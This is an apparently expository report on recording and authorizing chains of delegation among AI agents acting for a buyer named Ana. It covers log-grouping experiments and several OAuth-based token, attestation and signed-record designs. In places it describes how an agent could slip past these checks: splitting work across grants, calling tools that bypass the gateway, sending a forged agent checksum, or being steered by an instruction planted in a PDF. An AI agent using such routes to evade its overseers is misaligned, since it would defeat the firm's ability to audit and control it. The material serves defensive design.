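Someone could try to avoid attention by splitting a task among many grants. For example, ten grants might each allow reading one document, and an eleventh might allow sending them out. No single grant would look alarming, but an investigator could still group the events by the person who issued the grants. The gateway doesn't record calls that bypass it, although it would be suspicious if a tool the firm expects to be in use produced no events. The supplier would also want something like a signed delegation chain, because the gateway belongs to Ana's firm.

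### Three workflows and three ways to group events

To measure how badly ordinary methods fail, Mishra and Sharad generated artificial logs for three kinds of work. In one, an agent read from several tools in parallel and combined the results. In another, agents started other agents and passed authority to them. In the third, an agent retried failed steps and changed its approach. The simulation had 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and 3,000 runs of each workflow, and 10% to 40% of users had more than one delegation active at once. Depending on the tool, 60% to 80% of events had trace identifiers.

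The researchers compared CIM with three methods that had no delegation identifiers:

- Trace grouping combined events with the same trace-id. Where the trace-id was missing, it used a session or task identifier, or left the event on its own.
- Time grouping combined events that fell within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of each other. The paper reports the best of these for each workflow.
- Hybrid grouping started with traces and sessions, then merged groups that were close in time and had the same user, agent instance and tool. The researchers consider this closest to current practice in security monitoring.

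Recall is the fraction of a delegation's events that the method correctly places together. Ambiguity is the number of different groupings that fit the data, so 1 is the best score. The table in the paper gives these results:

| Workflow | Method | Median recall (5th percentile) | Median ambiguity (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Trace | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (2) |
| Parallel reads | Time | 1 (0.79) | 169 (314) |
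| Parallel reads | Hybrid | 1 (1) | 1,543 (1,543) |
| Several agents | Trace | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) |
| Several agents | Time | 1 (1) | 10,856 (12,379) |
| Several agents | Hybrid | 1 (1) | 107,718 (107,718) |
| Retries | Trace | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (2) |
| Retries | Time | 1 (0.68) | 130 (236) |
| Retries | Hybrid | 1 (1) | 1,107 (1,107) |

The clearest result is that trace grouping failed on parallel reads and retries. A typical delegation was split across 35 disconnected pieces of the causal record in the parallel-read workflow and 55 in the retry workflow, so an investigator who followed one trace would have found only about one event in twenty.

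The other methods' high recall is only limited evidence that they grouped events correctly, because recall doesn't fall when a method adds events that belong elsewhere. A method that put every event in the log into one group would have a recall of 1. The thousands of possible groupings for the hybrid method suggest that it had trouble keeping delegations apart, but the reported scores don't show how often it mixed them up.

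Ambiguity is also hard to interpret. Under the paper's definition, it should depend only on the data, but the table shows a different value for each of the three methods, which all received the same data. The measurement must therefore partly reflect how each method works. Trace grouping scored an almost perfect 1 on parallel reads while missing 94% of the typical delegation's events, so a method can evidently have low ambiguity and still be wrong.

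Some figures also appear under different methods in the text and the table. The ambiguity of 10,856 is for trace grouping in the text but for time grouping in the table. The 5th-percentile recall of 0.79 on parallel reads is for the hybrid method in the text but for time grouping in the table, where the hybrid has a perfect score. These discrepancies affect any ranking of the three methods, so the experiment is better evidence that traces can fragment a delegation than that one fallback is better than another.

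Mishra and Sharad intended the workflow with several agents to test how well each method performs when work is scattered among agents. It was a weaker test than intended because their simulation produced a single connected trace for each delegation. Trace grouping therefore did well, with a median recall of 1, which they acknowledge was a coincidence of the set-up. The result could be very different where a queue breaks the trace.

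CIM scored a perfect 1 on both measures for every event the gateway covered. This follows from the design, as the researchers acknowledge. The gateway both attached the identifiers and recorded the correct answers, so the test compared the identifiers with themselves. The simulation was set to send only 80% of calls through the gateway, and the score does not cover the rest.

The three methods in the experiment also don't include the most obvious competitor, a bare delegation_id in baggage, which Mishra and Sharad argue against on principle. If every identifier were genuine and arrived intact, it would probably have grouped events as well as the gateway did. A useful comparison would need to include forged identifiers, lost baggage and grants passed between agents, where the gateway should do better.

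### The cost of recording the grant

The researchers measured the overhead in a smaller test with real tool calls, which ran each workflow 50 times and produced about 70,000 events. CIM increased the average event by 72%, from 341 to 588 bytes, which adds only about 247 megabytes of storage per million events. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to the median call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Mishra and Sharad expect the overhead to be higher in a full-scale system.

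Searches ran at about the same speed with and without CIM. The benefit was that investigators needed fewer steps to write them:

| What the investigator wants to find | Steps without CIM | Steps with CIM |
|---|---|---|
| All actions under a delegation, across tools | 6–9 | 1–2 |
| How authority passed between agents | 5–8 | 1–2 |
| Whether a task expanded beyond its early actions | 7–11 | 2 |
| Sensitive data read and then sent outside | 8–14 | 2–3 |

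A step here is an operation such as joining two logs, matching a user's names in different systems or guessing where one task ends and another begins. The researchers counted these operations themselves and did not time investigators. In Ana's case, without a delegation identifier, the finance department would have to combine logs from P, R and the payment tool, match the accounts, choose a time window and then separate the records for the part from those for the laptop. With the identifier, it could search for del-ana-part and its descendants, then check whether the grant allowed the payment.

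## How does a token carry the chain of delegation?

A delegation identifier in the gateway's records helps the finance department find P's actions afterwards. But the payment tool has to check whether P is acting for Ana before it pays, using something P cannot alter, such as a signed token. Most token designs build on OAuth, a family of IETF standards that let people give software limited access to a service without giving it their password. The designs differ mainly in who vouches for the earlier delegations in the chain.

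### Exchanging one token for another

Ana's token tok-ana-001 identifies her but not P. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard from 2020, lets P exchange it for a token that identifies both of them. P sends the authorization server Ana's token as the subject token, along with an actor token that identifies P. The server checks both and issues a new token with Ana as the subject and P in a claim called act, short for actor.

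If R then has to search a price database for Ana, a further exchange uses P's new token as the subject token and R's own credential as the actor token. Leaving out the times, the result might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "auth.buyer.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "prices.buyer.example",
  "scope": "search",
  "jti": "tok-r-003",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-r.buyer.example",
    "act": {
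      "sub": "agent-p.buyer.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer act claim names the current actor, R, and the one nested inside it names the earlier actor, P. The scope now covers only searching, so R cannot use this token to pay anyone.

The actor token is optional. Without one, the server can issue a token that names only Ana, and that token doesn't show whether she or a program sent the request to the database. A missing act claim is therefore not evidence that a person acted directly.

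The server signs the whole token, so neither agent can change the chain afterwards, but P and R do not sign their own entries. The standard, as quoted in *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, says that a recipient must base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor, while earlier actors "are informational only". The database may refuse the search because it doesn't accept R, but it should not allow or refuse it because of P. Sharma goes too far in describing the entire act claim as informational, because the restriction covers only the nested actors.

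An auditor can treat the nested entry as the server's account of who acted earlier, but it is only as reliable as the server's checks. The standard does not require the server to confirm that the two tokens it receives belong to the same task, so a compromised agent might obtain a validly signed chain for a delegation that never happened. The depth of nesting is also an unreliable count of the agents involved, because a server that adds a layer at every exchange will list P twice if P exchanges its token twice.

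### Transaction Tokens

An access token is risky to pass around inside a firm. If P's token travelled from the payment gateway through five internal services, a fault in any of them could expose it to someone who could then use it elsewhere. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose stopping the access token at the entrance. The gateway hands it to a transaction token service, which issues a new token that is good for one transaction and typically lasts a few minutes at most. For Ana's payment it might look like this:

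```
{
  "iat": 1796133780,
  "exp": 1796134080,
  "aud": "buyer.example",
  "txn": "txn-8c1d",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "payments.part",
  "req_wl": "gateway.buyer.example",
  "tctx": {"order": "4471", "amount_eur": 4800, "limit_eur": 5000},
  "rctx": {"req_ip": "192.0.2.17"}
}
```

This token is valid from 14:03 to 14:08. The txn claim identifies the transaction, req_wl identifies the program that requested the token, tctx holds the details of the transaction, and rctx describes the circumstances of the request. Each service that receives the token must check the signature, the trust domain and the expiry time, and must pass the token on unmodified in its own calls. If a service changed the limit from 5000 to 9000, the next service would detect the change when it checked the signature, which it could not do when the limit travelled in baggage.

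The signature protects the values only from the moment the token service signs them. The service may work out the contents of tctx itself or take them from the requester, so a gateway with the wrong limit could get that limit signed. For scheduled jobs and similar cases, the draft also lets a program request a token for a user by presenting an unsigned description of that user. The token service must authenticate the program and decide whether it may do this, but the token could still name Ana as its subject on a day when she had not logged in. To find out whether she started the transaction, an auditor needs the token service's own record of what the requester presented.

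Each trust domain has exactly one logical token service, and nobody outside the domain may accept its tokens. This is partly because the names in a token are local to the domain. The subject "ana" has to be unique only within buyer.example, and the firm decides what "payments.part" permits. The issuer's name is optional because services in the domain will often know the signing keys already. The supplier would have neither the keys nor any way to interpret the claims.

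The token's short lifetime suits a payment better than a whole purchase. If the quote arrives a day after P asks for it, the payment needs a new token with a new txn, even though Ana's grant is the same. The txn claim can therefore identify the services involved in one payment, but it doesn't show which grant an action belonged to, a problem Mishra and Sharad proved exists for ordinary logs. The firm could solve this by having the token service put the delegation identifier in tctx.

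### Replacing the token at each change of agent

A basic transaction token stays the same however many agents handle it, so R would leave no mark on it. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, adds a claim called agentic_ctx and has the token service issue a replacement whenever another agent takes over. Suppose P asks R to research prices, and R asks a translation agent, T, to read a foreign catalogue:

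1. P calls the firm's gateway with an access token that names Ana as the subject and P as the actor.
2. The gateway sends this to the token service. The service validates it, copies the act claim unchanged and looks P up in a register of known agents.
3. The service issues the first transaction token, and the gateway passes it to R with P's request.
4. Before calling T, R sends the token back to the service and asks for a replacement.
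5. The service finds R in the register, leaves the identity claims alone, updates agentic_ctx and signs the new token. R sends this one to T.
6. T requests another replacement before it calls a dictionary service.

| Claim | First token | R's replacement | T's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| sub | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| act | P | P | P |
| txn | txn-5b27 | txn-5b27 | txn-5b27 |
| scope | research | research, or less | the same as R's, or less |
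| req_wl | gateway | gateway,R | gateway,R,T |
| originator (in agentic_ctx) | P | P | P |
| current_actor (in agentic_ctx) | P | R | T |
| hop_count (in agentic_ctx) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| min_assurance_level (in agentic_ctx, optional) | high | high | low |

The last row applies only if the firm grades its agents. The service keeps the lowest grade in the chain, so once T, an agent with a low grade, has taken part, no later agent can raise the chain's grade. This prevents an untrusted agent from getting a sensitive request approved by passing it through a trusted one. The service also refuses a replacement when hop_count exceeds the firm's limit, to stop agents from calling one another endlessly.

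By the third token, R no longer appears in agentic_ctx, which must name only the first and current agents. R is still in req_wl, but that list mixes agents with ordinary programs such as the gateway. The list's format is also uncertain, because Raut attributes the rule about separating names with commas to the base draft, but version 11 of that draft has no such rule. It requires the service to preserve the chain of requesters but does not specify how. A program written from the base draft alone might read "gateway,R,T" as one long name.

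The `act` claim is more seriously ambiguous. Under RFC 8693, the outermost `act` claim names the current actor, but in Raut's design it always names the agent that obtained the original access token. A dictionary service that applied the RFC 8693 rule to Raut's token would attribute T's call to P. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across access tokens, Transaction Tokens and cross-domain grants.

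Raut recommends replacing the token, but requires it only where the firm enforces rules based on the hop count or the assurance level. If R forwarded the first token to T, and T did the same, the dictionary service would receive a valid token that listed neither R nor T. Raut therefore advises services to treat hop_count as a lower limit where replacement is optional. The base draft also forbids replacing an expired token, so if R took ten minutes over its research, the token would have expired and R would have to start a new transaction.

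### Signing again at every hop

Both kinds of token depend on a central service to extend the chain. In Sharma's Identity Propagation Context, the services along the route do more of the work. Each one verifies the signature of the service before it, signs the same chain with its own key and sends it on. When R's request reaches the price database, the context might include these fields:

```
{
  "entityId": "agent-r",
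  "authorizedBy": "agent-p",
  "delegationChain": ["ana", "agent-p", "agent-r"],
  "delegationDepth": 2,
  "audience": "price-database",
  "issuer": "gateway",
  "expiresAt": "2026-12-01T13:20:00Z"
}
```

The delegation list must begin with a person or a system, and it ends with the current agent. Some fields repeat information from the list as a check. The depth must be one less than the length of the list, and authorizedBy must match the second-to-last name. A recipient rejects the context if either field doesn't match the list.

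These rules detect only changes that leave the fields inconsistent. A dishonest gateway could delete P from the list, reduce the depth to 1, change authorizedBy to "ana" and sign the result, and the fields would still match. Sharma acknowledges that each service can verify only its immediate predecessor, and that everyone has to trust the service that created the chain and every service that re-signed it. The draft does at least forbid shared-key codes, which any recipient could forge, for contexts that travel more than one hop.

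Like Transaction Tokens, the design is confined to one trust domain. It contains no permissions, so the database could read that R works for Ana through P but would have to look up elsewhere what R may do. Whoever creates the context must also know which service will make the final access decision, and Sharma says the design is unsuitable when that service is not yet known. This will often be the case for an agent that chooses its tools while it runs, so P's firm would need to create a new context for each tool once R had chosen it.

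### Evidence from each earlier step

In all these designs, someone who handles the chain later can drop an earlier actor. *OAuth Actor Receipts* explains that without separately signed evidence of the earlier steps, a recipient has to rely on the current issuer to have preserved the chain. It proposes an optional addition to supply that evidence.

A token can carry the chain of delegation as a hash chain. Suppose the authorization server signs a statement that Ana delegated to P. A later statement that P delegated to R includes a digest of the first, so nobody can remove the first statement unnoticed. As in a log, the hashes don't reveal a missing last link or a delegation that was never signed. The recipient also needs a trustworthy public key for every signer, which is manageable within one firm but difficult across several.

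*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to pass on a chain. Some disclose every actor, some only a subset, and some only the current one. In an earlier version, Prasad and colleagues explain that the work is needed because RFC 8693 permits nested actors without defining how to preserve or validate the path. Partial disclosure is useful for privacy, since Ana's firm might not want its supplier to know that a research agent had been comparing prices. But a supplier that receives a partial chain can't conclude that no other actors were involved, even if every signature in it is valid.

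### Obtaining a token from the supplier

P may need more than an introduction when it contacts the supplier. Suppose the supplier offers its negotiated prices only to registered customers. It won't accept a transaction token from buyer.example, so P needs a token that the supplier's own authorization server has issued. The IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026), a draft by Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, describes how to get one:

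1. P presents its token to its own firm's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to the supplier's server.
2. The firm's server issues the grant, a signed JWT.
3. P presents the grant to the supplier's authorization server.
4. That server checks the grant against the buyer's public key and its own policy, then issues an access token for the supplier's systems.
5. P uses this token to ask S for a quote.

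If S had to call a manufacturer's agent, the supplier would repeat the procedure with the manufacturer. The procedure still requires a prior agreement, because the supplier's server must already have decided to accept grants from Ana's firm.

The chain can lose information here when the buyer's server selects what to put in the grant, and again when the supplier's server selects what to copy into its token. The supplier might replace "ana" with the firm's customer number and omit P altogether. The txn value, the hop count and the list of requesters belong to the buyer's transaction token, so they will reach the supplier only if both servers carry them over. Some losses are desirable. For example, Ana's €5,000 limit should never be in the grant.

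Raut requires the token service to strip internal details when a transaction token leaves the domain. This is hard to reconcile with the base draft, which forbids anyone outside the domain from accepting such a token. A firm that follows the base draft would send a grant instead, and would have to keep internal details out of that too.

One authorization server issues the grant and the other receives it. If each logs the grant's digest next to the identifier of its own token, an investigator can connect P's request in one firm to S's work in the other, even when the two tokens have no name in common. The firms would have to agree to do this.

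### Comparing the designs

| Design | Central issuer | What each new agent adds | Replay of a stolen token | Revocation | How an earlier agent can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Needed for each new actor | A nested entry | Depends on the token's lifetime and on whether it is tied to its holder's key | Depends on the issuer | The issuer leaves it out |
| Transaction Tokens | Needed once per transaction | Nothing | Possible for a few minutes | Issued tokens normally last until they expire | Agents that only forward the token never appear |
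| Raut's extension | Needed at each change of agent | A name in req_wl | The same | The same, though the service can refuse a replacement | The agent forwards the token without replacing it |
| Identity Propagation Context | Not needed to forward an existing chain | A name in the list | The final service can reject a context it has seen before | Withdrawing one delegation is meant to cancel those below it | A service removes it and signs again |
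| Separately signed steps | Less trust in the latest issuer | A name and usually a signature | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Nobody signed the step, or the end is missing |

Size is rarely the deciding factor. In Raut's worked example, the second agent adds 39 characters to req_wl, or 52 once encoded. Separate signatures add more, at least 64 bytes each with the method that Sharma recommends by default. With names of ordinary length, a chain of ten agents would still stay under a few kilobytes.

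Replay is harder to deal with. Tulshibagwale and colleagues state that a transaction token does not resist it. A service can store each txn value and refuse to accept it again, but if the service runs on several machines, they must share the stored values. This check would also block legitimate work, because R could not search the price database twice in one transaction. A replacement token wouldn't help, since it keeps the same txn. The check makes more sense for the payment tool, where a second request in the same transaction is probably a mistake.

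A token's expiry limits how long it can be replayed, but revocation may not take effect until then either. If Ana cancels her order at 14:04, the payment token in the example still passes its checks until 14:08. The token service may check whether she has withdrawn the underlying access token, but the draft doesn't require it to, and a replacement may outlast the token it replaces. For a payment, the tool should check whether the order is still open instead of relying on the token alone.

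Transaction Tokens with mandatory replacement look like the most practical choice for Ana's firm inside the domain, because the firm already has to trust whoever runs its authorization systems. The supplier has no reason to trust that operator, so it would benefit more from separately signed steps.

### How settled these designs are

The OAuth working group held a series of online meetings in September 2026 and planned more for October, on whether long-standing assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that a proposal's appearance at these meetings does not make it an accepted standard. The documents had reached very different stages as of December 2026:

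| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Published standard since January 2020 |
| Identity chaining (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | Intended as a Proposed Standard; in the RFC Editor's queue in August 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | Working-group draft, version 11, valid until 31 January 2027; consensus reached by August, with submission to the IETF's steering group planned for December |
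| Agent extension (Raut) | Individual draft; version 02, dated May 2026, carried an expiry date of 23 November 2026 |
| Identity Propagation Context (Sharma) | Individual draft, intended as experimental; version 01 valid until 24 January 2027 |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Individual draft; version 01 carries an expiry date of 17 December 2026 |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Individual draft; version 00 carried an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |

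Authors often renew a draft after it lapses, so an expiry date does not mean they have abandoned it. But a firm that builds on Raut's agentic_ctx may have to change its software if the working group later chooses different fields.

### A permission is not a payment

Suppose the finance department confirms that the token service issued the payment token at 14:03. This shows that the service authorized a payment for Ana, but not that the payment tool received the token or that the money moved. The tool might have been down or rejected the payment because the supplier's account number was wrong. Someone might also have used the token twice within its five-minute lifetime, making two payments under one permission.

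The amount in the token is not evidence of the amount paid. Tulshibagwale and colleagues leave each service to decide how it uses the token's contents, so a badly written tool could verify the signature and then pay whatever amount was in the request. Holding the token does not identify the caller either, and the draft forbids programs to use it for that purpose. The firm has to establish what happened from the audit record and the bank statement, unless it also uses a separate kind of token that records completed steps.

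The audit record should refer to the token without containing it. Anyone who can read a complete token in a log before it expires may be able to use it, and logs often reach a central store within seconds. Tulshibagwale and colleagues therefore forbid logging complete transaction tokens. They allow a hash, which an investigator can match against the token service's records, or the claims with the signature removed. Two extra fields in the payment record would be enough:

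```
"txn": "txn-8c1d",
"token_sha256": "5d20..."
```

Searching for the txn value finds everything in the transaction, and the digest distinguishes the original token from its replacements, which share that value. Someone could recover a phone number from its hash by trying every possible number, but they couldn't recover a complete token from its digest this way because they can't guess the token's signature. The claims on their own are less safe to keep, because they may include personal data such as Ana's name or network address.

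Because the draft makes no exception for expired tokens, a firm that follows this rule won't have the signed original in its logs when a dispute begins months later. It will have only a digest in the payment tool's log and a matching entry in the token service's log, and Ana's firm controls both. To convince the supplier, the firm would need to have given an outsider the latest hash of the token service's log at the time.

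## What do signed step records and attestation add?

A transaction token can show that Ana's firm authorized a payment, but it doesn't record the work that led to the payment. If the finance department thinks €4,800 was too much, it will want to know which research P relied on to choose the supplier. *Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows* (Nennemann, 2026) proposes that agents sign a record of every task they perform, with links to the tasks it built on.

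### A signed record of each task

Suppose P asks R to compare prices and asks the translation agent, T, to find delivery times in a foreign catalogue. P then uses both results to choose a supplier. Its Execution Context Token (ECT) for that choice is a JWT with claims like these:

```
{
  "iss": "spiffe://buyer.example/agent/p",
  "aud": ["spiffe://supplier.example/agent/s",
          "spiffe://buyer.example/ledger"],
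  "iat": 1796132400,
  "exp": 1796133000,
  "jti": "task-4",
  "wid": "order-4471",
  "exec_act": "choose_supplier",
  "par": ["task-2", "task-3"],
  "inp_hash": "n4bQ...",
  "out_hash": "LCa0..."
}
```

The jti claim identifies both the token and the task, and exec_act names the action. The par claim lists the parent tasks and is empty if there are none. The optional wid claim groups the tasks of one workflow. Real tokens need standard 36-character identifiers instead of names like task-4.

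The last two claims are optional digests of the task's input and output. An auditor can use them to check which price list P used. Without them, the token shows only that P claims to have chosen a supplier.

P signs the token with the private key that belongs to its workload identity. Nennemann forbids shared-key message authentication codes.

P sends the token to the next agent in an HTTP header called Execution-Context and identifies itself in another header. If several parent tasks contribute to one request, the sender can include a separate Execution-Context line for each. The draft describes this only for requests. R and T return their results in responses, so Ana's firm would have to decide whether R and T attach their tokens to those responses or P looks the tokens up in a shared store.

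### What a list of agents would lose

The parent links turn the purchase into a graph:

```
               task-1: accept order (P)
                 /                  \
 task-2: compare prices (R)   task-3: find delivery times (T)
                 \                  /
               task-4: choose supplier (P)
                         |
               task-5: issue quote (S)
                         |
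               task-6: pay supplier (P)
```

The delegation chains from the previous kind of token would be "Ana, P, R" and "Ana, P, T". They show that both agents worked for P, but not how P used their work. At least three different histories fit the same two lists:

| What happened | Parents of task-3 | Parents of task-4 |
|---|---|---|
| P used both results | task-1 | task-2 and task-3 |
| T answered too late, and P chose on price alone | task-1 | task-2 |
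| P gave T a shortlist from R, and chose from what T returned | task-2 | task-3 |

These differences matter if the supplier was cheap but delivered a month late. In the first history, P had the delivery times and chose this supplier anyway, while in the second it never considered them. The join is hard to show in a trace because each span has only one parent unless a developer adds extra links.

The links are still P's own account of what it used. They also don't show how much each result influenced the language model, which might have received both and used only one.

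### Checking a token before acting on it

The recipient of a token must carry out 14 steps in order:

| Steps | What the recipient does |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Checks the token's format, type and signature algorithm |
| 4–8 | Checks that the key belongs to the named agent, that nobody has revoked it and that the signature is valid |
| 9–11 | Checks that the token names this recipient, has not expired and is recent, normally at most 15 minutes old |
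| 12–13 | Checks that the required claims are present and that the links between tasks are consistent |
| 14 | Adds the token to the audit ledger, if there is one |

Step 13 requires the task's identifier to be new and every parent to be in the ledger already or to have arrived with the request. No parent may be dated more than about 30 seconds later than its child, a tolerance that allows for clocks that disagree. Following the parent links must never lead back to the task itself. If any check fails, the recipient must refuse the request and log the failure, so a lost token for T's research could hold up the whole purchase.

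The ledger is optional, though Nennemann recommends it for regulated industries. It must number its entries in order, never change or delete them, and let auditors look up a task by its identifier. Someone independent of the agents should run it, preferably with a hash chain or Merkle tree to expose tampering.

Ana's firm would probably need a ledger. If the quote arrives the day after P asked for it, the tokens for the earlier tasks have expired, and a recipient that sees them for the first time has to reject them. The ledger would have recorded them while they were still valid. An auditor who checks the payment months later can't follow the 14 steps literally either, because every token will fail the expiry test. The auditor has to verify the signatures with the old public keys, which the firm must have kept, and use the ledger to confirm that the tokens were valid when they arrived.

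The rule about parents causes a problem when a token passes from one firm to the other. S can accept P's token for task-4 only if it can also find task-2 and task-3, and it can accept those only if it can find task-1. P would have to send S the whole history, including the fact that it had compared prices. P could instead send no token with its request. S's quote would then have no parents, and P's payment token could list both the choice of supplier and the quote as parents. Nennemann's example, in which a bank's agent combines its firm's risk analysis with an outside agency's credit rating, is structured this way. However, no signed link would show which request the quote answered.

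By late November 2026, the IETF's tracker still listed only the first version of Nennemann's draft, which was dated 25 February and expired on 29 August. The tracker showed no replacement, and Nennemann doesn't appear to have written a successor. A firm could still copy the design for its own agents, but a supplier's software probably won't support the tokens.

### Three meanings of "attested"

Vendors and draft authors call several quite different things attested:

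| Kind of evidence | Who vouches for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A statement signed by the agent | The agent | P's token for choosing a supplier |
| A statement signed by an independent issuer | A service that P does not control | A policy service's approval of the payment |
| Evidence about the running software | A verifier that has checked measurements | A finding that P runs on an unmodified release of its runtime |

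An ECT belongs in the first row, and Nennemann calls such tokens self-asserted. A second signature makes a statement harder to deny, but may add less than it seems to. *XAIP Receipts* (2026), an individual IETF draft that allows one or two signatures per receipt, warns that two signatures don't establish that either party observed every field, or that the parties didn't collude.

Products that offer "attestation" may provide different kinds of evidence. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) uses the word for a signed token that contains permissions and a digest of the person's original instruction. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) proposes a token in which a key tied to a device confirms that a particular person approved one action. This design also assesses the integrity of the device on which Ana gives her approval, but that assessment wouldn't show whether anyone had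 modified P.

### Measuring the software that runs P

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which became RFC 9334 in January 2023, describes the third kind. It defines roles that different machines or companies can fill. If the supplier wanted assurance about P before giving it confidential prices, they might be:

| Role | What it does | Who might fill it |
|---|---|---|
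| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The server that runs P |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The maker of the server's security chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The publisher of P's runtime |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those values and a policy, then issues an attestation result | A checking service that the supplier trusts |
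| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The supplier's pricing system |

The evidence is stronger than P's own statement because a separate part of the server takes the measurements. The RFC calls this part the attesting environment and the software it measures the target environment. A target environment can also measure other software, which creates layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the core of the operating system, which could then measure P's runtime. Each layer measures the next before starting it, and the next layer must not be able to change that measurement. Someone who replaced the runtime file would therefore change the measurement, and the replacement couldn't restore the original value.

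The result can reach the supplier in two ways. In the passport model, P's server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result, and shows it to the supplier and anyone else who asks. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the supplier, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model requires less contact with the verifier, but the server can store a result and present it later, so the supplier has to decide how old a result it will accept.

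If P's language model runs on another company's computers, measurements of the buyer's server leave out a large part of the relevant system. The IETF's architecture allows a lead attester to collect evidence from several components and pass it on, but the model's provider would have to produce its own evidence.

### A checksum of the agent's settings

*Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026) proposes a simpler check called Agentic JWT. A library in the client's software gathers the agent's name, system prompt (the model's standing instructions), tool definitions and settings such as the model's name. It puts them in a fixed order and computes their SHA-256 digest, called the agent checksum.

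When Ana's firm registers P, it sends all these components to its authorization server, which recomputes the checksum and stores it. Each time P needs a token, the library recomputes the checksum and sends only that to the server, which compares it with the latest registered checksum. If they match, the server issues a token that contains the checksum and normally lasts five minutes.

The default, shallow checksum includes each tool's name, description and parameters. A deep checksum also includes the source code of each tool's function, with comments and formatting removed.

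| Change to P | Does the checksum change? |
|---|---|
| Someone adds "prefer supplier.example" to the system prompt | Yes |
| Someone gives P another tool | Yes |
| The payment tool's code now sends money elsewhere | Only with a deep checksum |
| That code is the same, but a function it calls has changed | No, even with a deep checksum |
| The firm switches to a model with another name | Yes, if the registered settings include the name |
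| The provider changes the model but keeps its name | No |
| Someone changes the indentation of the system prompt | No |
| P reads a malicious instruction in quote.pdf | No |

Ignoring indentation when computing the checksum avoids false alarms but could hide a real change. If an exception applies to only one rule because it is indented beneath that rule, removing the indentation might make it apply to every rule without changing the checksum.

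The printed specification is also inconsistent with its sample code. The text requires a standard JSON format without spaces between fields, but the code uses a Python function that inserts them. A client that followed the text and a server that followed the code would compute different checksums for the same agent, even if neither program was malicious.

A more basic weakness is that no independent component measures the running agent. The server recomputes the checksum from the components at registration but not when P asks for a token, so a modified library could send the registered value whatever prompt P was using. The value is also easy to obtain because every token contains a checksum, even though Goswami wants only the authorization server to be able to read the stored ones. An impostor would still need the client's ordinary credentials, and P's private key wherever a service demands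 proof that the caller holds it.

Goswami lists a modified library and a copied agent with an identical checksum as threats. The draft proposes comparing checksums to defend against the copy, but the copy would pass because its checksum is identical. The draft's other defence, verifying that the library is genuine, is more promising. Remote attestation could verify this, and the checksum would then add useful detail about the prompt and tools. The draft is valid until 29 December 2026, and its mechanisms are the subject of a US patent application, which a firm should consider before adopting them.

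### One record before the request and one after

An independent service can instead record what it allowed P to do. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes two linked records for this, and sets out their contents in a companion draft, *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (2026). For Ana's payment, they would work like this:

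1. P's request to pay €4,800 goes to a service that evaluates the firm's policy.
2. The service signs a permit. This records the policy, the decision (allow, deny or challenge), the agent, the action and a digest of the request.
3. The service sends the request to the payment tool.
4. It signs a closure record with the digest of the request as sent, the digests of the response it received and the response it passed on to P, and the outcome.
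5. An auditor checks both signatures and compares the two request digests.

If someone changed the payee after the approval, the digests should differ. The two response digests could similarly show that the service altered the payment tool's answer before P received it.

The digests cover the request's body but not its address or HTTP headers, so a payment sent to a test system and the same payment sent to the live one could have identical digests. For firms that need to cover the address and headers too, Munoz suggests an additional signature over the full request.

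Before hashing the body, the service also removes passwords and details that vary between attempts, such as timestamps and idempotency keys. An idempotency key lets a payment system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. Removing it keeps the digest the same when P retries, but a second payment of the same amount can then have the same digest as a retry. An auditor would need the records' other fields, and probably the bank statement, to tell them apart.

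In the existing implementation, the comparison in step 5 is much weaker than it looks. Munoz discloses that the software copies the digest from the permit into the closure record instead of measuring the request again, so the two digests will match unless someone has tampered with the records. Just before sending the request, the software compares it with the approved one and blocks it if they differ, but it doesn't sign a separate record of that check. An auditor who has only the permit and the closure record has to trust that the check took place.

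The software can also issue a permit and leave P to send the request with P's own credentials. In that mode, the software doesn't enforce the decision and normally has only P's report of the outcome, so it grades the evidence with labels such as "caller_report_unverified". Ana's firm should avoid this mode for payments.

The software doesn't yet produce the signature format that the drafts require for registration in a SCITT transparency log. It also doesn't yet fill in the field for the person the agent acts for, so the permit for this payment would identify P but not Ana. One author at Keel API, the company that publishes the software, wrote both drafts, which are valid until 19 January 2027.

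### Four ways the evidence can fail

Each mechanism reacts differently to a compromised signer, a misleading input, old evidence or a missing signature:

| Problem | Execution Context Token | Remote attestation | Agentic JWT | Permit and closure record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compromised signer | Whoever has P's key can sign false tasks | Whoever has the measuring component's key can sign false evidence | A modified library can send the registered checksum | P's key is no use for forging permits, but the issuer's key is |
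| A sound agent misled by its input | Valid record of a bad action | P passes | The checksum matches | The policy may refuse the request |
| Stale evidence | Recipients reject expired tokens | An old result can hide a later change | A change may go unnoticed until the next token | The digests match even if Ana has since cancelled |
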